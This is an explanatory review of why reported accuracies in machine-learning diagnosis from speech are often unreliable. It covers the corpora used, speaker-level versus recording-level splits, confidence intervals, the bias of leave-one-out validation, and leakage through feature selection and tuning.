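# The reliability of reported accuracies in speech-based diagnosis by machine learning

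## How a study turns recordings into an accuracy figure

Speech-based diagnosis is the attempt to tell from a recording whether the speaker has a particular illness. Speech-language pathologists have long judged patients' speech by ear. Researchers now try to automate that judgment with machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. In *Clinical Decision Support Using Speech Signal Analysis*, De Silva, Madanian and colleagues (2025) found 389 papers from 2010 to 2022 that analysed speech for a medical purpose. Of these, 221 concerned neurological diseases and 98 psychiatric disorders such as depression. Among the 72 neurological studies that used their own recordings, 40 were about Parkinson's disease.

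There is a good biological reason to try diagnosing illness from speech. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (Ng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that speaking takes precise control of more than 100 muscles. Before any muscle moves, the speaker has to form a thought and find words for it. Depression and schizophrenia mainly disturb how thoughts form, Alzheimer's disease in its early and middle stages makes words harder to find, and Parkinson's disease weakens the movements, so the voice becomes quiet, breathy and monotonous.

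Many papers report that a program separates patients from controls (people without the illness, recorded for comparison) with an accuracy above 90%. Many of those figures are too high, and understanding why requires knowing how studies produce them.

### From the clinic to a table of numbers

A hospital team that wants to detect Parkinson's disease from speech first needs a corpus, a collection of recordings with a diagnosis attached to each speaker. The patients and controls should be alike in everything except the disease, which is hard to arrange. In *NeuroVoz*, Mendes-Laureano, Gómez-García and colleagues (2024) describe building a Spanish corpus of this kind. They recruited patients through the neurology services of two hospitals in the Madrid area. They excluded smokers, regular drinkers and anyone with another condition that affects the voice, and they recorded patients two to five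 hours after a dose of medication. They chose controls to match the patients in age and sex, but the patients still averaged 71 years old and the controls 64.

Next the team decides what people should say. Mendes-Laureano and colleagues asked each speaker to hold the five Spanish vowels, repeat 16 short sentences, say "pa-ta-ka" as fast as possible and describe a picture. Holding a vowel strains the muscles of the larynx and requires almost no memory, so it suits studies of Parkinson's disease. For dementia, researchers prefer a picture description, because the speaker has to notice what is happening and find the words for it. The usual picture is the "Cookie Theft" drawing from a standard language examination. For depression, they tend to use interviews.

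A picture description may last a minute, and many teams cut it into segments. The organisers of ADReSS, a 2020 competition in recognising Alzheimer's disease from speech, used a program that picked out the stretches loud enough to be speech and capped each at ten seconds (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2020, *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*). They obtained 4,077 segments from 156 speakers, which multiplied the number of examples by about 26 without adding any people.

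A classifier, the program that will assign the diagnosis, works on numbers, so the team has to turn each segment into a list of numbers called features. Some are familiar to phoneticians, such as pitch, loudness, jitter (how much the length of the voice's vibration varies from one cycle to the next) and shimmer (the same for its strength). Engineers have compiled standard sets of features. eGeMAPS is deliberately small, with 88 values per segment, which its designers chose for their link to the physiology of the voice. ComParE has 6,373, most of them statistics (means, ranges, percentiles) of a shorter list of basic measurements.

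The newer alternative is an embedding, the list of numbers that a pretrained speech model produces to represent a recording. One well-known model, wav2vec 2.0, learned general patterns of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio, and a team with few patients can use what it learned. The drawback, as Ng and colleagues point out, is that the individual numbers in an embedding are hard to relate to a disease. This is also true of many ComParE features.

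Finally, the team trains the classifier by giving a learning algorithm the features of many segments and their correct labels. The algorithm adjusts a rule until its output fits those labels. Luz and colleagues tried five common algorithms, including decision trees, which classify a segment through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new segment the label of the most similar stored segment. They then classified each speaker by majority vote, so a person with 25 segments counts as a patient if the classifier labels at least 13 of them that way. Some studies skip the vote and report accuracy over segments or recordings instead of speakers, so a reader has to check which accuracy a paper reports.

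### Dividing the data

The team cannot test its classifier on the examples used to train it. With the nearest-neighbour method, for example, each segment's nearest neighbour would be itself, and the accuracy would be 100%. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) explains that a separate test is needed so that the algorithm does not succeed merely because it "remembers" what it has already seen.

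The team divides its data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The team uses the validation set to choose settings, such as which features to keep or how complicated a rule to allow. It holds back the test set until everything is fixed, then uses it to measure the result. *S-DiverSe* (2026), a study of Spanish and English disordered speech, used 70% of its data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. One of its corpora, TORGO, has 15 speakers, so 20% of them is three people.

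With so few speakers, many teams use cross-validation, which uses every speaker for testing at some point. In k-fold cross-validation, the team divides the data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. *Toward Interpretable Voice-Based Parkinson's Disease Screening* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used five parts with a similar mix of patients and controls in each, pooled the predictions from all five rounds, and computed one score from the pool. Classifiers often need features on a common scale, and the study calculated that scale in each round from the training parts alone, because an average taken over all the data would contain information about the part left out.

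Leave-one-speaker-out cross-validation is the extreme case, with only one speaker in each part. Luz and colleagues ran it on the 108 speakers in their training set and also tested on 48 speakers they had kept separate. Their nearest-neighbour classifier scored 57.4% in cross-validation and 45.8% on the separate speakers. The model they adopted as the competition's acoustic baseline scored higher on the separate speakers, at 62.5% compared with 56.5% in cross-validation.

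Whether the imagined team splits its data by recording or by speaker matters more than its choice of k. Suppose it has 100 speakers with 25 segments each, 2,500 in all, and wants to test on a fifth of the segments. It can set aside 500 segments at random, which is a recording-level split. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) calls this "record-wise". Or it can pick 20 speakers and set aside all their segments, which is a speaker-independent or "subject-wise" split. Both test sets hold 500 segments, so "we used 80% of the data for training" could describe either split. Under the recording-level split, almost every speaker in the test set is also in the training set, which is called speaker overlap.

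A diagnostic accuracy should describe the task a clinic needs done, which is diagnosing new patients whose recordings were not in the model's training data. A speaker-independent split tests this by keeping all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. A recording-level split can put the same person's recordings in both, so it measures how well the model labels further clips of people whose diagnoses it was trained on.

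The owners of some corpora have tried to prevent the problem. One Parkinson's dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive, has 240 rows from 80 people, and its owners warn users in the description that the rows are not independent and that ordinary methods therefore do not apply. *Ranking pre-trained speech embeddings in Parkinson's disease detection*, a 2025 comparison of two versions of wav2vec, took a simpler approach with its Spanish data and kept only one recording per person for each task.

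### What the figure measures

For every speaker in the test there is now a prediction and a true label, and a confusion matrix counts how the two combine. The acoustic baseline of Luz and colleagues makes a good example because its test set was small and even, with 24 people who had Alzheimer's disease and 24 who did not. Their published scores correspond to these counts:

| | Classified as Alzheimer's | Classified as control |
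|---|---|---|
| 24 speakers with Alzheimer's | 18 | 6 |
| 24 controls | 12 | 12 |

Accuracy is the share of all speakers whom the classifier labelled correctly, (18 + 12) / 48 or 62.5%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients it correctly identified, 18 of 24 or 75%. Specificity is the share of controls it correctly identified, 12 of 24 or 50%. The classifier therefore did no better than chance on the controls, which the accuracy figure alone does not show. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is also 62.5% here because the two groups are the same size.

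F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive results that are correct. Precision is 18 of 30, or 0.60, and the formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

F1 does not count the 12 controls whom the classifier correctly identified, so it can be misleadingly high when patients outnumber controls. The Oxford data, a public set of Parkinson's voice recordings, has 147 recordings of patients and 48 of controls. A program that always answered "Parkinson's" would have an accuracy of 75.4% and an F1 of 0.86 on this set, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Yuan and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.810 on the Oxford data, which is therefore more informative than a plain accuracy of 0.810 would be.

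Most classifiers produce a score and compare it with a threshold to get a yes or no. Lowering the threshold catches more patients but also raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control. Suppose three patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three controls score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A clinic would still have to pick a threshold, and it can't work out from the AUC how many missed patients and false alarms to expect there.

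All of these scores measure agreement with the diagnosis on file, which may be wrong. Ng and colleagues cite evidence that doctors misdiagnose Parkinson's disease nearly half the time in its first five years, and that the clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease has a specificity between 44% and 71%. A program trained on these diagnoses learns some of the doctors' mistakes and is scored as correct when it repeats them.

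### The corpora, and why they are small

A handful of corpora recur throughout this literature.

| Corpus | Speakers | Recordings | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford/UCI Parkinson's voice data | 31 or 32 (8 of them controls) | 195 | Held vowel |
| UCI, multiple types of recording | 20 Parkinson's, 20 controls | 1,040 (26 each) | Vowels, numbers, words, short sentences |
| MDVR-KCL (King's College London) | 16 Parkinson's, 21 controls | Two tasks each, about 150 seconds per recording | Reading aloud, conversation |
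| NeuroVoz | 54 Parkinson's, 58 controls | 2,977 | Vowels, sentences, rapid syllables, picture description |
| TORGO | 8 with dysarthria, 7 controls | About 16,600 utterances in the subset that *S-DiverSe* used | Single words, set sentences |
| ADReSS (subset of Pitt) | 78 Alzheimer's, 78 controls | 4,077 segments | Picture description |

Dysarthria is slurred, weak or slow speech caused by impaired muscle control. TORGO's patients include people with cerebral palsy. The University of Pittsburgh recorded Pitt, a larger collection, between 1983 and 1988, according to *Beyond surface form* (2025). Some participants came back for several sessions. The ADReSS organisers selected a subset of Pitt with equal numbers of patients and controls, matched for age and gender. Work on depression relies heavily on DAIC-WOZ, a corpus of English interviews in which an animated figure on a screen asks the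 questions. Each participant has a score from a depression questionnaire.

Sources disagree even about how many speakers some datasets contain. Yuan and colleagues give the Oxford data 31 speakers, 23 of them patients, whereas Chaibub Neto and colleagues count 32, with 24 patients. At six or seven recordings per person, either number fits the total of 195. Mendes-Laureano and colleagues report 112 speakers in NeuroVoz, but their breakdown by sex adds up to 108, which is also the number in *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026). According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Parkinson's Speech with Multiple Types of Sound Recordings* (2014), the second UCI corpus comes with a further test set of 28 people. All 28 are patients, so the set can be used to measure a classifier's sensitivity but not its false-alarm rate.

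These collections are tiny by the standards of speech technology. Ng and colleagues note that dementia studies often work with tens to hundreds of minutes of speech, far less than developers use to train ordinary speech recognition. The supply of patients limits the size of a collection. Mendes-Laureano and colleagues state that the size of NeuroVoz was determined by how many patients came through the two neurology services. Diagnosis is also a limit because it takes specialists' time. Each NeuroVoz patient has scores on two clinical scales for Parkinson's disease, an expert rated every voice, and an ear, nose and throat doctor examined the participants. A definitive diagnosis of Parkinson's takes 2.75 years on average, which makes early cases especially hard to collect.

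Privacy adds to the difficulty, because a voice can identify its owner and here it comes attached to a medical record. The NeuroVoz team needed approval from hospital ethics boards and signed consent from every participant, and it let only one specialist have contact with each patient. Researchers have to apply for the Pitt recordings, and PC-GITA, a Colombian corpus of 50 patients and 50 controls, is available only on request. These restrictions make it hard for hospitals to pool their recordings.

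Larger collections get their size by simplifying the task or the diagnosis. mPower, a smartphone study in the United States, gathered 65,022 recordings from 5,826 people, but the participants reported their own diagnosis and the only voice task was a ten-second vowel. Arora and Tsanas (2021), in *Assessing Parkinson's Disease at Scale Using Telephone-Recorded Speech*, analysed vowels from 1,078 people with Parkinson's disease and 5,453 controls, recorded over ordinary telephone lines. Collections with more clinical detail are smaller. Bridge2AI-Voice, a US National Institutes of Health project covering several groups of diseases, recruited at five North American sites, and its first release had 306 participants (PhysioNet, *New Dataset*, 2025).

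## Why a small number of test speakers gives an uncertain result

Luz and colleagues tested their Alzheimer's classifiers on a sample of 48 speakers. Another 48 people, recruited in the same way, would have produced a somewhat different accuracy, because a few more or a few fewer of them would have been easy to classify. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. A clinic wants to know the true accuracy, which is the share of correct answers among all the people on whom it might use the classifier. The accuracy measured on a sample is only an estimate of the true accuracy, and it can be a poor estimate when the sample is small.

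### The margin of error

The classifier is either right or wrong about each speaker, so a test on n speakers resembles n tosses of a biased coin, where p is the chance of a correct answer. From one sample of speakers to the next, the measured accuracy varies with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose a classifier labels 41 of 48 speakers correctly, an accuracy of 85.4%. The standard error is √(0.854 × 0.146 / 48) = 0.051, or about 5 percentage points. Roughly 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the simplest 95% confidence interval is 85% plus or minus 10 points.

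That simple interval is unreliable when n is small or the accuracy is close to 100%. A classifier that got all 48 speakers right would have a standard error of zero, so the interval would contain only 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true accuracy p for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p itself. For 41 correct out of 48 it runs from about 73% to 93%, and for 48 out of 48 it runs from about 93% to 100%.

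An accuracy of 85% on 48 speakers could come from a classifier that is wrong about one person in fourteen or from one that is wrong about more than one in four. The acoustic baseline of Luz and colleagues, with 30 of 48 correct, has a Wilson interval of 48% to 75%, which includes 50%, so the baseline may be no better than chance. Sensitivity and specificity are even less certain, because each is measured on only half the speakers. The baseline's sensitivity of 75% (18 of 24 patients) has an interval of 55% to 88%.

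Turning the formula around gives the number of speakers a study needs. For a margin of 5 points either way at an accuracy of 85%,

n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196.

Halving the margin of error from 5 points either way to 2.5 requires four times as many test speakers, about 784 instead of 196. NeuroVoz has 112 speakers in all, so even testing on all of them would not achieve the 5-point margin.

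Comparing two classifiers is just as hard. One competition entry might classify 41 of the 48 speakers correctly, and another 38 of the same 48. Only the speakers on whom the two entries disagree can help show which is better. If the first entry alone was right about six speakers and the second alone about three, ranking the first above the second is close to arbitrary, because nine tosses of a fair coin come out at least as uneven as 6–3 about half the time.

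Coin tossing is also the best case. It treats the classifier as fixed, whereas a different sample of people would have produced a different classifier as well as a different test. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the combined effect for brain scans, where studies face the same shortage of patients. Varoquaux generated artificial data, estimated a classifier's accuracy by cross-validation, and then checked the estimate on 10,000 new examples. From these simulations and from real scans came a rule of thumb:

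| Examples in the study | Typical margin of error |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

About one estimate in ten misses by more than the margin shown. For 100 examples, coin tossing alone would give ±7 points.

A public competition to recognise schizophrenia from brain scans shows the same uncertainty in real results. The organisers scored every entry on two test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28. Varoquaux compared the two scores and found that they commonly differed by up to about 15 points.

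### Many segments from few speakers

Cutting recordings into segments does not remove this uncertainty. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 85% of 714 segments from 38 speakers. With n = 714, the formula gives a margin of error of only 2.6 points, but it assumes that the results for the segments are independent. Results for segments from the same person are not independent. If the classifier labels one clip of a hoarse but healthy man as Parkinson's disease, it will probably make the same mistake on his other clips.

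The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the segments do. For n speakers with m segments each, it is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how alike a speaker's segments are. When the quantity of interest is accuracy, "alike" means that the classifier tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. If ρ is 0, the segments are as good as independent. If ρ is 1, the first segment from each speaker settles the rest. In the example, m is 714/38, or about 18.8, and the results are as follows:

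| ρ | Effective sample size | Margin of error at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 714 | ±2.6 points |
| 0.05 | 378 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.2 | 157 | ±5.6 points |
| 0.5 | 72 | ±8.2 points |
| 0.8 | 47 | ±10.2 points |
| 1 | 38 | ±11.4 points |

At ρ = 0.8, the 714 segments give about as much information as 47 independent ones. Increasing that number substantially would require more speakers. Cutting the recordings into shorter segments only raises m, and as m grows the effective sample size approaches n/ρ, which here is 47.5.

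Statisticians call the denominator of the formula the design effect. It comes from trials that assign whole classes or clinics, rather than individuals, to a treatment. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values of ρ in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. In an example from *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, even a ρ of 0.05, with groups of 20, nearly doubles the number of participants needed compared with a trial that assigns individuals.

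Segments of one person's speech should be much more alike than students in a class, since they share a voice, a diagnosis and usually a microphone. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but there is direct evidence that errors are concentrated in particular speakers. *Cross-Lingual Parkinson's Disease Severity Assessment Using Pre-trained Speech Embeddings* (2026) compared several methods of grading how badly the disease had affected a person's speech. In every dataset, all the methods misclassified most segments from some of the speakers with severe symptoms. These speakers' recordings contained odd silences, short effortful bursts of speech and large swings in volume. Adding more segments from such a speaker mostly repeats the same mistake.

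Treating utterances from the same speaker as independent makes confidence intervals far too narrow. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) demonstrated this for speech recognition by simulating a comparison of two programs' word error rates. The simulation used 3,000 utterances in blocks of 30, as if 100 speakers had each supplied 30, and set ρ, the correlation between utterances in the same block, to 0.4. The 95% confidence intervals that assumed independence contained the true difference only 41% of the time. Even at ρ = 0.05, they contained it only 78% of the time. Correct intervals at ρ = 0.4 were 3.5 times as wide, as the design effect predicts (1 + 29 × 0.4 = 12.6, and the square root of 12.6 is about 3.5).

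The simplest remedy is to classify each speaker by majority vote over their segments and use the number of speakers as n. Extra segments still help, since a vote over 25 segments can be steadier than a judgment from one. To report accuracy over segments instead, researchers can use a bootstrap. From a test set of 38 speakers, a program draws 38 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the accuracy over all the segments of the drawn speakers, then repeats the whole process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting accuracies form the 95% confidence interval.

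*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) recommends this method to speech researchers. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) uses it with 1,000 draws and calls it standard practice in evaluating speech systems. However, the method needs a reasonable number of speakers. Liu and Peng's proof for their version assumes that the number of blocks keeps growing, so it does not show that the method works for a test set of three people.

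### An experiment with 65,000 responses

The calculations so far rest on formulas and on data from other fields. *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (Rutowski, Harati and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of corpus size directly on speech. All six authors worked for Ellipsis Health, a company that develops software to detect depression from speech. They had more than 65,000 labelled spoken responses, enough to simulate hundreds of small studies and see how much the results differed.

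The experiment used five training-set sizes and six test-set sizes, in all 30 combinations. The data were drawn 25 times for each combination. The method, the population and the labels stayed the same from draw to draw, so any differences among the 25 results came from which responses happened to be in the sets. The experiment covered two kinds of model, one based on the words people said and one based on the sound of their voices. The tests were also repeated on speakers whose ages differed from those in the training data.

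Results were noisy when the test set had fewer than 1,000 responses, even with a larger training set. Performance became stable only when the training set had at least 2,000 responses. The language and acoustic models both showed this pattern, as did the age-mismatched test set.

The finding about test sets agrees with the coin-tossing formula, which gives a margin of about 2 points for 1,000 independent cases at 85% accuracy, compared with 10 points for 48. It should also hold for newer models than those in the experiment, which date from 2022, although Rutowski and colleagues posted the preprint at the end of 2024. A better pretrained model may learn from fewer than 2,000 examples, but its measured accuracy will still depend on who happens to be in the test set, unless the model is so accurate that its results can vary little.

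The figure of 1,000 is only a guide. The experiment counted responses rather than speakers, so 1,000 responses came from fewer than 1,000 people if some people gave several. The data are private, so outsiders can't rerun the experiment, and the conclusion that small corpora are inadequate is in the interest of a company that owns a large one.

One feature of the design, however, makes the results look steadier than they would be in practice. Rutowski and colleagues always chose their models' settings on the same development (validation) set of 7,000 responses, however small the training and test sets were. A team with only 100 speakers would have to choose its settings on perhaps ten of them, so its choices would also vary by luck and add to the spread of results.

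### The case against leaving out one speaker at a time

Varoquaux has argued in several papers against leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each test set is a single case. The main experiment, in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues, 2016), covers 31 classification tasks on brain data. For each task, they ran cross-validation on half the data and compared the estimated accuracy with the accuracy on the held-out half.

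In one study, leaving out one subject or session at a time gave more variable estimates than repeated random splits, the method the study recommends. With 40 speakers, a team using repeated random splits would pick eight at random for testing, train on the other 32, and record the accuracy. It would do this 10 to 50 times, picking a new random eight each time, and average the results. The splits have to be speaker-independent, meaning that no speaker appears in both the training and test sets of the same split.

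*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) is a published exchange among reviewers and researchers. In it, Varoquaux argues that a test set of one person measures a classifier very poorly because it produces only a single right or wrong answer. Varoquaux adds that running many such tests does not make up for this, and advises putting 10% to 20% of the data in each test set.

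Repeated splits give a modest improvement over leave-one-out. In the 2017 simulations, leave-one-out had a margin of error of 19 points with 30 examples, compared with 15 for repeated splits. With 100 examples, the margins were 10 and 8. Varoquaux also tested an ideal classifier, which made the best possible decision from knowledge of how the data had been generated and so had nothing to learn from the sample. With this classifier, the two methods had the same errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from which people are in the corpus, so dividing 40 people differently cannot make the result as certain as one from 200.

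A paper that uses repeated splits may report "85% ± 2%", where the second number comes from how much the accuracy varied between splits. This margin is too small because the splits reuse the same people, so their results agree with each other much more than results from new people would. In the simulations, with 100 examples and 50 splits, this calculation gave a margin of 2 points when the actual margin was 8. For leave-one-out, it gave 7 points instead of 10. A reader who sees a suspiciously small margin can ignore it and calculate a Wilson interval from the number of speakers.

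An AUC computed from leave-one-out predictions also tends to be too low, as Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) showed in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. For example, in a study of 50 patients and 50 controls, a classifier that has found nothing useful might simply output the share of patients in its training set. That share is 49/99 (0.495) when the person left out is a patient and 50/99 (0.505) when the person is a control. Every patient therefore scores below every control, and the AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

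Real classifiers lean towards the training average less strongly. On random data, logistic regression, a common simple classifier, had a mean AUC of 0.23 under leave-one-out. Austin and colleagues propose removing a random training example with the opposite label to the held-out one each time, which keeps the training set's class balance constant. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81. When they reanalysed four published medical models, the gain was 0.02 or less, so the bias is small where a classifier has found a solid signal.

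An AUC can't be computed from a single speaker, so a study that leaves out one speaker at a time has to pool the predictions from all rounds first. Ferrer and colleagues recommend pooling for small datasets in general. Varoquaux, in the exchange with Little, rejects it because each prediction comes from a model trained on the other speakers in the pool, so the predictions are not independent. Larger test sets, each with the same proportion of patients, avoid most of this difficulty because the proportion of patients in the training set then stays the same from round to round.

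Leave-one-speaker-out testing trains on nearly the whole corpus, which helps when there are only 30 or 40 speakers. It also involves no random split that a team could redo until the result looked better. The resulting accuracy is noisy, but nothing in these studies suggests that it is inflated, provided that all of the test speaker's recordings are left out of training.

### How noise turns into inflation

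A classifier's accuracy on a small test set is as likely to be too low as too high. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression*, using brain scans from 1,868 people, half of whom had depression. A classifier trained on most of the scans was right about 61% of the time. When they tested the same classifier on many small random groups, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% in groups of 20 and from 51% to 79% in groups of 100.

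They also reversed the experiment, varying the number of people in the training set and always testing on 300. Some classifiers trained on 20 people did badly, but none scored above 70%. The very high accuracies appeared only when the test set was small. A dummy classifier that ignored the scans produced the same kind of scatter around 50%, so the effect is not specific to brain scans and applies equally to speech.

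If every team tested one classifier once and published the result regardless, any single reported accuracy could be far off, but the average over many studies would be about right. The average becomes too high when someone picks the best of several noisy results. Suppose ten classifiers all have a true accuracy of 75%, and each is tested on a different group of 48 speakers. The best of the ten will score about 84% on average, by luck. If all ten are tested on the same 48 speakers, the best score is still too high on average, but by less, because the classifiers tend to misclassify the same people.

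Journals do some of this choosing when they prefer high results, and a single team can do it by trying several analyses and reporting the best one. Varoquaux ran almost 50 standard variants of one analysis on brain recordings after swapping the labels in half of the sessions, so that the true accuracy was 50%. With all 12 sessions, the variants scored between 44% and 52%. With six sessions the best variant reached 57%, and with four it reached 71%. A researcher could have defended any of these variants in a paper.

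## Choosing features and settings on data that should be kept for testing

Trying ten classifiers and reporting the best is a small search in speech research. A team may start with the 6,373 ComParE features, keep the few that best separate patients from controls, try dozens of classifier settings, and train each version several times. If data from the test speakers influence any of these choices, the reported accuracy tends to be too high. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model or its designers before testing. Leakage hides overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in the available data that do not hold for new people.

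### A strong feature made of noise

Suppose a corpus has 20 patients and 20 controls, and the 6,373 features measured for each speaker are independent random numbers unrelated to the disease. The true correlation between each feature and the diagnosis is then zero, but in a sample of 40 the measured correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√39, or 0.16. A correlation of 0.56 or stronger, in either direction, occurs by chance in about one feature in 6,400, so the strongest of the 6,373 should reach about 0.56.

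To see how well that feature "diagnoses" the 40 speakers, convert the correlation r into the gap between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations within a group:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 1.12 / 0.83 ≈ 1.35.

A threshold halfway between the averages lies 0.68 standard deviations from each. If the values follow a bell curve, 75% of the speakers fall on the correct side, so one column of random numbers classifies about 30 of the 40 correctly. The ten strongest columns have correlations between about 0.48 and 0.56, and a classifier that added up the values in those columns would classify about 97% of the same speakers correctly.

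The same calculation for other sizes of study gives:

| Speakers | Random features | Strongest correlation | Speakers that one feature classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 88 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 40 | 6,373 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 100 | 6,373 | 0.37 | 65% |
| 400 | 6,373 | 0.19 | 58% |

Real ComParE features overlap heavily, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones. But even 88 random features, the number in the eGeMAPS set, produce one that looks useful by chance.

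### Selecting before the split and after it

Choosing features on all the speakers before cross-validation inflates accuracy, and it is a less obvious mistake than reporting accuracy on the training speakers, which few researchers would do. Suppose a study picks the ten strongest features using all 40 speakers and then runs five-fold cross-validation. In each round the classifier trains on 32 people and is tested on the other eight, which looks correct. But the ten features were chosen because they happened to separate all 40 people, including those eight. The accidental pattern is therefore also present in the test speakers, and a simple classifier will score above 90% even on pure noise.

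The correct order is to set the eight speakers aside first and rank the features on the remaining 32. The strongest random feature will now look even better on the training speakers, with a correlation of about 0.62 and 78% of them classified correctly. The other eight speakers had no part in the choice, so the feature is still random for them and accuracy averages 50%. The team then has to repeat the selection in every round. If the features are noise, the team will select a largely different set each time, which is a useful warning.

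Feature selection can reduce overfitting, because a classifier with fewer features is less able to fit noise. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that 25 of 54 studies had fewer than 30 people per group, and it lists feature selection among the techniques that make such results more credible. But selecting features before the data are split into training and test sets inflates the reported accuracy.

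Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, used simulations to measure the resulting bias. They had surveyed 55 machine-learning studies in their own field, autism, and found that studies with smaller samples tended to report higher accuracies. For the simulations, they generated artificial people with 50 random features each, in two equal groups, so an unbiased test should give 50% accuracy. They ran the simulation 50 times at each sample size, from 20 to 1,000 people.

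They tried two methods. One kept the ten features that differed most between the groups and passed them to logistic regression. The other used a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups, and also used that kind of classifier to discard features. They then varied which steps used the test data:

| Steps that used the test data | Accuracy on noise |
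|---|---|
| None | About 50% at every sample size |
| Feature selection and tuning of settings | Well above 50% in small samples, and still above it with 1,000 people |
| Feature selection only | Above 50% at every sample size |
| Tuning only | Detectably above 50% at 56% of sample sizes for the support vector machine and 2% for logistic regression |

Selecting features on all the data inflated accuracy far more than tuning the classifier on all the data. Vabalas and colleagues acknowledge that this ranking depends on the set-up, because their methods relied heavily on narrowing down 50 features. In a study that tunes a flexible classifier without selecting features, tuning could be the main source of bias. When Vabalas and colleagues tuned the support vector machine over more settings, its accuracy on noise rose.

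They also ran a version with a real signal, in which ten of the 50 features differed between the groups by half a standard deviation. The best possible rule for such data is right about 79% of the time. With sound validation, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off near 77% at about 700 people. With selection and tuning on all the data, accuracy was higher at every sample size, and often reached 100% with fewer than 60 people. The inflation was smaller than on pure noise, so leakage inflates accuracy most where speech carries the least information about the disease.

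### What honest selection cannot repair

Selecting features inside the training folds removes the bias from the reported accuracy, but the classifier is still trained on very few people. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2021) explain in *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* why a small sample is a bigger problem when there are many features. They imagine a scientist trying to detect mild cognitive impairment from two measures of speech. One is the type-to-token ratio, which reflects how varied a person's vocabulary is, and the other is lexical density, which reflects how much information the words convey.

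With only the first measure, a modest number of speakers covers the range from low to high fairly well. With both, the same speakers are spread over a square, and parts of it may be empty. For example, the corpus may include nobody who has a varied vocabulary but conveys little information. Berisha and colleagues call these empty regions blind spots. Two classifiers can do equally well on every speaker in the corpus and still give opposite diagnoses throughout a blind spot, and nobody can tell from the corpus which is right.

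Each added feature multiplies the number of combinations that the speakers have to cover, so blind spots increase quickly. This problem is called the "curse of dimensionality." If each feature could only be high or low, ten features would have 1,024 possible combinations, and 40 speakers could cover at most 40 of them, or about 4%. With 88 features, there would be more than 10²⁶ combinations.

The curse of dimensionality does not always make a classifier unreliable. If a straight boundary separates patients from controls, the number of speakers needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. An empty region of the feature space also does no harm if no future patient falls in it. The problem is serious when the corpus comes from a narrow group of people, because the clinic will then see patients who fall in the empty region, and no way of dividing the corpus into training and test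 sets can reveal this beforehand.

Berisha and colleagues advise teams with little data to start from a short list of features that existing theory links to the disease, such as pauses and vocabulary in cognitive decline. If a team fixes this list before looking at its own recordings, it also avoids leaking information from the test data through feature selection. Berisha and colleagues recommend recording the same people on different days and dropping features that vary too much, since many common speech features change considerably from day to day even when a person's condition does not.

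### Settings, seeds, copies and averages

Tuning leaks information from the test data when a team reports accuracy on the same folds it used to choose its settings. The support vector machine in the Vabalas simulations had two settings with seven values each, or 49 combinations. If someone ran five-fold cross-validation on all 49 and reported the best accuracy, that figure would be too high for the same reason that the best accuracy among ten classifiers is too high.

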